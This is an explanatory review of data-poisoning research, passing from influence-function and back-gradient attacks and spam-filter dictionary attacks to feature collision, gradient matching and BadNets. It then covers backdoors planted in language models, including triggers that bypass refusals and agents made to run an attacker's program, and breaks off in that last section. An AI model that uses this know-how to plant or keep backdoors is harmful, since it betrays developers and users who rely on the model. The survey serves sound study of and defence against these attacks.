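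A model with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, or about 200 billion for a network with 450,000 weights, which is small by modern standards. Inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to $p^3$. A technique called conjugate gradients avoids building the full matrix by solving for the inverse's effect on one vector at a time. However, Muñoz-González and colleagues note that the victim's training must reach its minimum with high precision or the gradient will be inaccurate. Developers usually stop training deep networks well before that point, and the training of a deep network can end at many different points.

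### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for small linear models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to larger models, mainly to find out which training examples were responsible for a prediction. Adding an example $z$ to a training set of $n$ examples changes the weights by roughly

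$$\Delta \hat{w} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z, \hat{w})$$

where $H$ is the average Hessian over the training set. An example has a large influence if the model currently gets it wrong, or if it pushes the weights in a direction in which the other examples barely resist. This extends the idea of leverage to models with many weights. Koh and Liang state that the resulting attack is mathematically equivalent to the one on support vector machines. Their contribution was to make it cheap enough for larger models and to test it on images that look unaltered.

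"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (Koh and Liang, 2017) retrained only the last layer of Inception, a large image classifier, to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of these 591, the paper tried to make the classifier get the image wrong by changing training images too slightly for anyone to notice. Changing one training image was enough for 57% of the 591, changing two for 77%, and changing ten for all but one. Each attack targeted a single test image and used its own poisoned training set.

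The result assumes that the attacker knows the model, the training set and the exact test image. The changes to the poison images are smaller than the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the images in that format would erase the changes. Although the network is deep, only its last layer learns from the poison, and that layer is a simple linear classifier with a single best solution. The researchers expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

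Influence estimates are much less reliable when all of a deep network is being trained. Koh and Liang's predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes, but their network was tiny, with 2,616 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep ones such as ResNet-50. They were highly imprecise for models trained on ImageNet, a very large image collection. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) because the cause of these errors remained unclear.

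The joint effect of many poison samples is hard to estimate even for simple models. The formula describes a small change, and *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that it can be far off for a group of examples. In the straight-line example, the formula predicts a slope of 0.80 for one poison point at $(1, -1)$, close to the true 0.82. For nine such points it predicts -0.80, when the true slope is about 0.05. The formula ignores the poison points' own contribution to the Hessian, which reduces their effect on the slope. An attacker can avoid this error by taking small steps and retraining after each one, as Koh and Liang did, but that makes the attack slower.

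### Running training backwards

Back-gradient optimisation doesn't require training to reach a minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues treat training as a fixed number of steps $T$, each of which moves the weights a little way down the slope of the training loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The poison influences every step, and each change carries over into later ones. To add up these effects, the attacker starts with the finished model and works back to the beginning while keeping two running totals. The total $dw$ is how much the attacker's loss depends on the weights at the current step, and $dx_c$ is how much it depends on the poison sample:

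$$dx_c \leftarrow dx_c - \eta\, dw\, \nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}, \qquad dw \leftarrow dw - \eta\, dw\, \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$$

Both updates require the weights as they were at that point in training. Storing every version of a large network would take too much memory, so the algorithm reconstructs the earlier weights by undoing the training steps one at a time. The running time is proportional to $T$, and the attacker can reduce it by stopping training early. The experiments used between 60 and 200 steps. However, the attacker needs to know more about the victim than with the previous method, including the step size and ideally the starting weights.

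Training by gradient descent with a fixed step size seems impossible to reverse exactly. Engstrom and colleagues say it can't be reversed, while Muñoz-González and colleagues say it can. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights, which the attacker no longer has, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. If each step of a straight-line fit removes 10% of the remaining distance to the best slope, reversing one step recovers 99% of the earlier distance, but reversing 60 steps recovers only about 55%. Smaller steps reduce the error. Gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running average of past updates, is reversible in principle, but rounding introduces errors.

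The attack worked well on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam filters on 100 emails and added up to 20 poison samples. At a poisoning rate of 15%, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear filters and 25% for a small neural network. They then trained a deeper network, with more than 450,000 weights, on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 plus ten poison images. Its error hardly changed, while the same attack raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. They had made it possible to calculate gradients for a deep network, but those gradients did not produce an effective attack in this very small test, which they describe as a proof of concept.

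Engstrom and colleagues have since made this approach work on a deeper network. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the model at a few points during training and reruns the steps between them when it needs the weights from a particular step. For a 1,000-step training run, it could keep around 30 saved states and run about 4,000 steps. The gradients are exact, but for ordinary training they were useless and often infinite. A tiny change in the poison could greatly change the result of training, so the gradient for one version of the poison predicted little about the effect of similar versions.

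The researchers solved this by changing the network being trained. They replaced some of its operations with smoother ones, changed the order of others and scaled down its final output. They then optimised 1,000 poison images in a training set of 40,000 (2.5%). Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 92% to 78%. They retrained from new random starting weights at every step, so the attack didn't depend on one particular set of weights. The attack required many training runs, each with a backward pass that takes more computation than ordinary training.

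Researchers also still differentiate through training to attack simpler models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses this method against regression models, and other researchers have adapted back-gradient optimisation to time series from industrial sensors. Some targeted attacks on deep networks avoid the long backward calculation by choosing poison samples whose gradient matches the one the attacker wants training to follow.

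### Poison built for a substitute model

Poison computed for a substitute model transfers to the victim's model if both react to the same samples in the same way. In the straight-line example, the poison at $(3, -3)$ almost flattened the least-squares line, but it has no effect if the victim minimises the sum of distances instead of squared distances. The ten clean points then pull the slope towards 1 with a combined strength of 10, while the poison pulls against them with a strength of 3, so the slope stays at 1.

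Muñoz-González and colleagues tested transfer between two linear classifiers and a small neural network, on spam and ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment). Poison computed for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other. It had a smaller but still noticeable effect on the neural network. Poison computed for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. The attacker in these tests had the victim's exact training data and only had to guess the model, so an attacker without that data would probably do worse.

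With handwritten digits, poison computed for a linear classifier had no effect on a deep network, and poison computed for the deep network worked no better on the linear classifier than random label flips. The changes computed for the deep network were almost invisible and too small to affect a linear classifier. An attack that relies on one model's sensitivity to tiny details is unlikely to affect a model without that sensitivity.

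Poison transfers more easily between similar networks. When Engstrom and colleagues added the poison computed for their smoothed network to the training set of an ordinary version, its accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This matters because an attacker can't make the victim use a smoother network. Cinà and colleagues write that transferred attacks succeed with high probability under "mild conditions", but the digit results suggest that these conditions exclude some ordinary pairs of models.

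Not knowing the training data can weaken the attack even when the attacker guesses the model correctly. If the attacker computes the point $(3, -3)$ for a data set of ten points but the victim has a hundred, all at $(1, 1)$, the slope falls only to $91/109$, or about 0.83.

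## Untargeted attacks that lower overall accuracy

To lower a model's overall accuracy, an attacker needs poison that changes its answers on many ordinary inputs. This is easier with simple models, where each parameter affects many answers. For example, the spam filter SpamBayes keeps one score per word, so the score for "meeting" is used for every email that contains the word. A deep network has so many weights that it can often learn a poison sample as an exception without changing its other answers.

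### Dictionary emails and SpamBayes

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes affects rare words most. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. The word "meeting" appears in 400 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails, while "quarterly" appears in 20 legitimate emails and 1 spam email. Both words have a raw score of about 0.05, which is strong evidence of legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 101 emails containing the whole dictionary, and staff report them as spam. The score of "meeting" rises to only 0.23, but the score of "quarterly" rises to 0.83, so it now counts as evidence of spam.

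The message score that SpamBayes computes from these word scores lies between 0 and 1:

$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}$$

$H$ is close to 1 when most word scores are high, and $S$ is close to 1 when most are low. If an email contains plenty of strong evidence on both sides, both numbers are close to 0 and the message score is about 0.5. The default cut-offs are 0.15 and 0.9, so the filter marks such an email "unsure". The attacker can do harm just by making the evidence mixed. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam" for legitimate mail, because users then have to sort it themselves.

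The filter's training set contained 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. One list of attack words came from a spelling dictionary and another from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The 90,000 most common Usenet words did more damage than the 98,568 dictionary words because they included slang and common misspellings. With the Usenet list, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack emails made up 1% of the training set. It is unclear whether the 36% includes mail marked "unsure". The attack hardly changed how the filter classified spam.

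These results apply to a filter that relies entirely on word scores. In SpamAssassin, a similar learning method is only one part of the filter, so the same emails would probably do less damage, but Nelson and colleagues didn't test this.

### One poison image or several hundred

In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* reported that adding one optimised image to 100 training images raised error rates to 15–20%. Adding a mislabelled image without optimising its pixels raised them much less.

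The tiny training set probably exaggerated the effect. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran the same attack on 1s and 7s with training sets of increasing size, always adding 3 poison images for every 100 clean ones. The attack became less effective as the set grew. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tried four newer attacks on the full set of 1s and 7s, about 13,000 training images. The best attack used about 390 poison images and raised the error rate by only 2.4 percentage points. The classifier has 784 weights, one per pixel, and a training set of 100 images presumably leaves many of them poorly determined, so a single odd image can change them a lot.

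### Why email is easier to poison than digits

Suya and colleagues found that the four attacks were about equally effective on any one dataset, but that the damage varied enormously between datasets. They explain this variation with three properties of the scores that a linear classifier uses to choose between two classes. The classifier computes a score by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding up the results. The separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, the spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and the range is the gap between the lowest and highest scores that any permitted input could get. A model should be hard to poison if the separation is large compared with both the spread and the range.

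These are Suya and colleagues' results for support vector machines, with 3 poison samples per 100 clean ones:

| Task | Error before | Increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income from census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
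| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and legitimate email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error rate before the attack does not protect a classifier. After the researchers removed the borderline cases from the Enron emails, the classifier made almost no mistakes on the rest, yet the attack was slightly more effective there than on the full set.

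The range matters because it limits how badly a poison sample can fit the clean model. Training chooses the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the poisoned model's total can't be higher than the clean model's total on the same mixture. The clean model's total is its usual loss $L_{\text{clean}}$ plus its loss on the poison, and the range limits the second part. Since the error rate is never higher than the loss,

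$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,(1 + R)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the number of poison samples per clean sample and $R$ is the range. (The term $1 + R$ is for support vector machines; other losses have a different term.) If the clean loss is 0.05 and the range is 4, no attack with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ can raise the error above 20%. If the range is 100, the formula gives a limit of more than 300%, which guarantees nothing. Email probably has a large range because a message can contain almost any combination of words, while a pixel has to lie between black and white.

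Suya and colleagues also worked out the best attack on a simplified classifier with a single input variable and two classes that each follow a bell curve. The attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. With enough poison, the classifier reverses its answers, so an error rate of 1% becomes 99%. Reversal therefore does more damage when the classes are well separated, but it is also harder to achieve.

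The evidence from real data is weaker than the mathematics. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that it is a correlation, and three of the seven datasets are pairs of digits. The results on the Adult dataset fit the pattern only because the researchers calculated the separation and spread from inputs that the clean model classifies correctly.

### Deep networks

Deep networks initially seemed almost immune to untargeted poisoning. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) called the back-gradient attack on neural networks ineffective because it lowered accuracy by less than 1%. When Lu and colleagues ran the attack on 42,000 images of handwritten digits, it took 2,153 hours (about three months) and lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, by 0.09 percentage points.

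In 2022 they introduced a faster attack called TGDA, which trains a second network to produce all the poison images together. The images keep their correct labels and, when the victim is a neural network, look much like clean ones. A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented Gradient Cancelling, which first picks harmful weights and then computes poison that should make training arrive at them. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, again with 3 poison images per 100 clean ones:

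| Victim | Accuracy before | Label flips | TGDA | Gradient Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.79 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18 (18 layers), CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy most on logistic regression, the linear model. Among the networks, the largest lost the most accuracy, but it also classified the hardest images, so the table doesn't show that bigger networks are easier to poison.

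Even with one label-flipped image for every clean one, the networks' accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. That is hard to reconcile with the flipping rule in the 2022 paper, which replaces each digit $y$ with $10 - y$ and would produce as many 3s labelled 7 as 3s labelled 3. Perhaps the flips in this test were random, which would leave the correct label the most common one for each digit.

TGDA poison computed for the convolutional network also lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poison computed for logistic regression itself did. Attacks on deep networks may therefore transfer better than the much smaller digit test by Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested.

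### Which weights poison can reach

Lu and colleagues asked whether such small losses were due to weak attacks or to a built-in limit. TGDA changed the weights of the convolutional network by 74% of their overall size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting the weights directly, with a change of only 50%, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Harmful weights therefore exist close to the normal ones, but it is hard for an attacker to find training data that leads to them.

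Training settles where the pushes from all the samples on the weights cancel out. To make training settle at chosen weights $w$, the attacker needs poison that balances the clean data there:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

where each $g$ is an average gradient. In least-squares fitting, one sample can push as hard as the attacker likes if its values have no limit, so any amount of poison is enough to reach any weights. In logistic regression, harmful weights misclassify many clean samples, and those samples push the weights to shrink. Only samples that the model classifies correctly push the weights to grow, and they push less once the model is confident about them. Lu and colleagues show that this growing push, multiplied by the weights, is never more than about 0.28 per sample. The attacker therefore needs at least

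$$\tau = \frac{\langle w,\, g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28}$$

poison samples per clean sample. If the numerator is 0.14, that means one poison sample for every two clean ones, and no better algorithm can reduce it. In a test with four small clusters of points, poison lowered accuracy from 100% to zero only once its amount reached this threshold.

For the overwritten weights of the four networks that Lu and colleagues tested, the threshold was between 0.98 and 2.48, which means the attacker would have to supply about half to 70% of all the training data. But these figures use the formula for two classes, and the networks had ten or more. The limit they can prove for these networks is at least four times lower. For networks, that limit is also only a minimum, so an attacker who exceeds it may still fail.

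Poisoning below the threshold can still lower accuracy. The threshold applies to one particular set of weights, and an attacker may need less poison to produce others that are less harmful. Gradient Cancelling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points with far less poison than the threshold.

That loss depends heavily on what the attacker may put in an image. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the loss on digits fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 22.79 to 11.28 for logistic regression. The logistic regression result also shows that a linear model can be vulnerable on ten digits even if it is robust on some pairs. When Engstrom and colleagues required valid pixel values on CIFAR-10, the attack did almost no damage, but their own attack still lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points. Their result is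 the strongest evidence so far that a small share of poison can lower a deep network's overall accuracy, at least when the attacker knows a great deal about the victim.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that poison with reversed gradients substantially reduced accuracy, and that the loss lasted through five passes over the digit images. This was a short training run on an easy dataset, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. Untargeted attacks generally still seem to require poisoning a meaningful share of the data. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with either 600 million or 13 billion parameters.

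### When routine testing doesn't protect the victim

A developer who tests the model on clean, correctly labelled data will usually notice a large drop in overall accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts this with backdoors, which can leave accuracy on clean data high. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of targeted attacks on language models, the poison affected on average only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks, too few for standard evaluation to reveal. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has little reason to choose an untargeted attack.

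Some attackers benefit when the victim notices the drop in accuracy. According to Nelson and colleagues, a spammer may want the filter to mark so much legitimate mail as spam that users switch it off, which lets all the spam through. Testing helps only if the company catches the problem before deployment or can go back to an earlier filter.

The developer also needs something to compare the result with. Anyone who trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 knows it should reach about 95% accuracy, and would be suspicious of 89%. A company that trains its first model on its own data has no such figure and might accept 89% as the best it can do. A company that retrains every week can compare versions, but may attribute a loss of one or two points to changes in the data.

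If the test data comes from the same source as the training data, it may contain the same errors. Suppose an employee keeps reporting newsletters as spam and the company sets aside some of the reported mail for testing. A filter that has learned to block newsletters will then do well on the test.

A slight drop in overall accuracy can also hide serious damage to a small group. If the error rate rises by 30 percentage points for 2% of inputs, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. Suya and colleagues write that many realistic attackers would target a particular group or a single input rather than try to cause general damage.

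A developer who notices the drop in accuracy still has to find the samples responsible. Removing the samples with the largest training loss left nearly all of TGDA's damage in place. Nelson and colleagues had more success detecting dictionary emails. They trained small filters on 20 emails, with and without the suspect one, and checked how many of 50 other emails each filter classified correctly. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The test caught all the dictionary emails without flagging any ordinary spam, but one email among 20 has far more influence than one among 10,000. The test also missed attack emails aimed at one future message, because they had little effect on how the filter classified mail the company already had.

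## Targeted and backdoor attacks

A deep network can memorise a poison sample with little effect on its other predictions. This protects it against untargeted poisoning but makes it easier to attack on a single input. An attacker who controls labels can add that input to the training set with the wrong label, and the network will memorise it. It is harder to cause the same error using only correctly labelled samples, or to cause errors on inputs the attacker has never seen.

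### Feature collision

An attacker may want a classifier to mistake one particular photo of a fish for a dog. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) achieve this by slightly changing the pixels in a photo of a dog until the network represents it in almost the same way as the fish. A human checker still sees a dog and labels it correctly.

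The representation is the list of numbers that the second-to-last layer produces, written $f(x)$ for an image $x$. The last layer is a linear classifier that draws a boundary between these lists. If $t$ is the target (the fish) and $b$ is the original dog photo, the poison image is

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The left-hand term pulls the poison towards the target fish in the network's representation, the right-hand term keeps its pixels close to the dog photo, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. When the victim trains the last layer, the poison lies among the fish but is labelled "dog", so training rotates the decision boundary to put the poison on the dog side. The target lies in almost the same place as the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too.

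An attacker using feature collision needs the network's weights but not the training data. This is realistic in transfer learning, where a developer takes a public network and retrains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on the task Koh and Liang had used, telling dogs from fish. Koh and Liang's attack had worked 57% of the time with one altered image. Feature collision worked on all 1,099 test images, also with one poison image per target, and reduced overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on average.

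The setup made success very likely, though. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% success isn't generally possible.

The attack is much harder when the victim retrains every layer. In a CIFAR-10 test with a poisoned frog and a target aeroplane, retraining changed the early layers so that the frog's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed about the same. To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poison images from different originals and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time with bird targets and dog poison images. With aeroplane targets and frog poison images, it succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of those the network classified with the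 least confidence. The network was small, had 74.5% accuracy, and started from weights already trained on clean data.

### Gradient matching

A network that starts from random weights has no fixed representation for the attacker to exploit. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) attacks such networks by imitating the effect of a mislabelled image. If an otter photo labelled "dog" is added to the training data, its gradient pushes the weights at each training step towards classifying the otter as a dog. An attacker can alter correctly labelled dog photos so that their gradients push the weights in the same direction.

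Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce and $g_p$ the combined gradient of the altered dog photos. The attacker maximises their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_t, g_p) = \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker computes both gradients on one clean, fully trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and changes each pixel by no more than a set number of brightness levels. Victims usually shift, crop and flip their training images at random, so the attacker does the same during the calculation. Geiping and colleagues ran the search from eight random starts, with 250 steps each, and kept the best result.

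They also prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step of the victim's training makes the wrong answer on the otter more likely. The alignment assumption is the weak point because the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, and the victim's training passes through many others. When they measured alignment, it stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned ResNet-18 but turned negative in a clean network.

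Gradient matching takes little computation because the attacker never differentiates through the training process. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, differentiated through a few training steps at a time on 24 networks, which took as much computation as about 8,900 passes over the training set. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Gradient matching took less than four hours.

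Researchers altered 0.05% of ImageNet's more than one million training images, changing brightness by at most 8 levels out of 256. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on this data then gave target images the attacker's chosen label 80% of the time. The experiments typically used ten targets and eight newly trained networks for each, so the success rates are rough. The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. For the one target they tried, the model ranked the false label first in one of five runs and among its top five labels in every run.

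### Trigger association

Feature collision and gradient matching require the attacker to choose the target before training. A backdoor works on any input to which someone can add the trigger, including inputs chosen after training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) add training images that contain the trigger and have the label the attacker wants. Because the trigger predicts that label, the network learns to rely on it.

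The BadNets paper explains a backdoor using two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the classification if the trigger is present. A customer who specifies the network's design would notice an extra network, so the poisoned training has to find weights that let the original design do both jobs.

In one experiment, a backdoored classifier for US road signs mistook stop signs with a particular kind of sticker for speed limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor also partly survived transfer learning. After the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

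Gu and colleagues assume a dishonest contractor who controls all the training, so their results are weak evidence of what an outsider who can only contribute data could do. Work by Chen and colleagues, also from 2017, is more relevant to that case because, according to Shafahi and colleagues, about 50 training examples were enough to create a backdoor.

### The same attacks under the same conditions

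These papers used different networks, datasets and limits on the poison, so their success rates aren't comparable. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues built a common benchmark and found that published attacks were "highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup" and may not carry over to realistic settings. Tom Goldstein, a co-author, had also worked on feature collision, so the benchmark was partly a check on his own results.

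The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for three network designs trained from scratch. The attacker alters 1% of the training images by at most 8 brightness levels, and each rate covers 100 fixed cases. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the benchmark themselves and took the other rates from Schwarzschild and colleagues.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
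| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, computed on one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, computed on two networks of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Feature collision, which had worked every time in transfer learning, almost never works when the victim trains a model from scratch. Gradient matching does much better, but its success also depends on the setup. In Geiping and colleagues' own tests on ResNet-18, with the same share of poison but changes of up to 16 brightness levels, it succeeded 90% of the time instead of 45%. An early version worked every time until the victim began shifting and cropping the training images, which cut its success rate to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91% once the attacker included the same shifting and cropping when calculating the poison.

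### 250 documents in a language model

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that the model learns from poisoned documents. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

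The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model received 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each began with an excerpt from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

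The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly deteriorated.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, but the larger model was affected at least as much. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest by the end of training. With 500 documents, the final increases were similar across all four sizes.

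Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might have needed less poison, which would have offset the weakening effect of their extra clean text. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time, so a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect when the model stayed the same size.

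This is probably the same effect as with the new product name in the spam filter, since clean documents don't contain the trigger.

The number of documents, 250, has no special meaning, however. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee one poisoned web page in the training data could make that page longer. Getting documents into the training data is still the main obstacle, since they also have to survive the cleaning that Graf and colleagues studied.

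### When the number changes

The researchers repeated the test with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its training on data containing 0.1% to 5% poison. Again, the number of poisoned samples the model saw mattered more than their share of the data. But the model needed more samples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of updates to learn the behaviour. When batches were entirely poison, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples. An outside attacker's documents would normally be scattered through the training data, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

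Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They then fitted a formula for the success rate with $k$ poison samples among $n$ training samples:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poison samples among 1,000, or about 34 among 100,000. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

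The extra data in this experiment consisted of harmless questions and answers, which have no bearing on when to refuse. The number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poison samples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

Training settings mattered more than the amount of data. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poison samples, whether the full training set had 1,000 samples or 100,000. With the set fixed at 1,000, changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, changed the number of poison samples needed from 20 to 90.

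### False facts without a trigger

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. The attack needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

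A share of 0.001% is about six times the 250 documents' share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, but still only a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. False medical claims, like common words in the spam filter, have to compete with unpoisoned text on the same subjects, so the gibberish experiment doesn't imply that a fixed number of documents would be enough for this attack.

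Theoretical work also has not settled whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling exponents that depend on the regime, and it cites other work from 2026 that still models the effect as a function of share.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

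The fine-tuning that precedes a model's release can weaken a backdoor, and so can more training on clean text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the German backdoor slowly faded when the poisoned Pythia models were trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but three mixtures were too few to explain the pattern. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning in the Llama experiment, another 100,000 clean samples reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

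The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. Ordinary safety training targets harmful answers, but a developer has no particular reason to target a sudden change of language.

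The study did not test whether a harmful backdoor from pretraining (the long first stage on general text) survives full safety training. This is hard to test partly because a model that has only been pretrained continues harmful text anyway, so a backdoor that triggers harmful answers has no measurable effect until safety training is complete. Earlier evidence was mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that a backdoor that triggers gibberish survived later training, while one that bypassed safety training mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

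### Backdoors in agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, training them on example conversations, safety preferences and command-line tasks.

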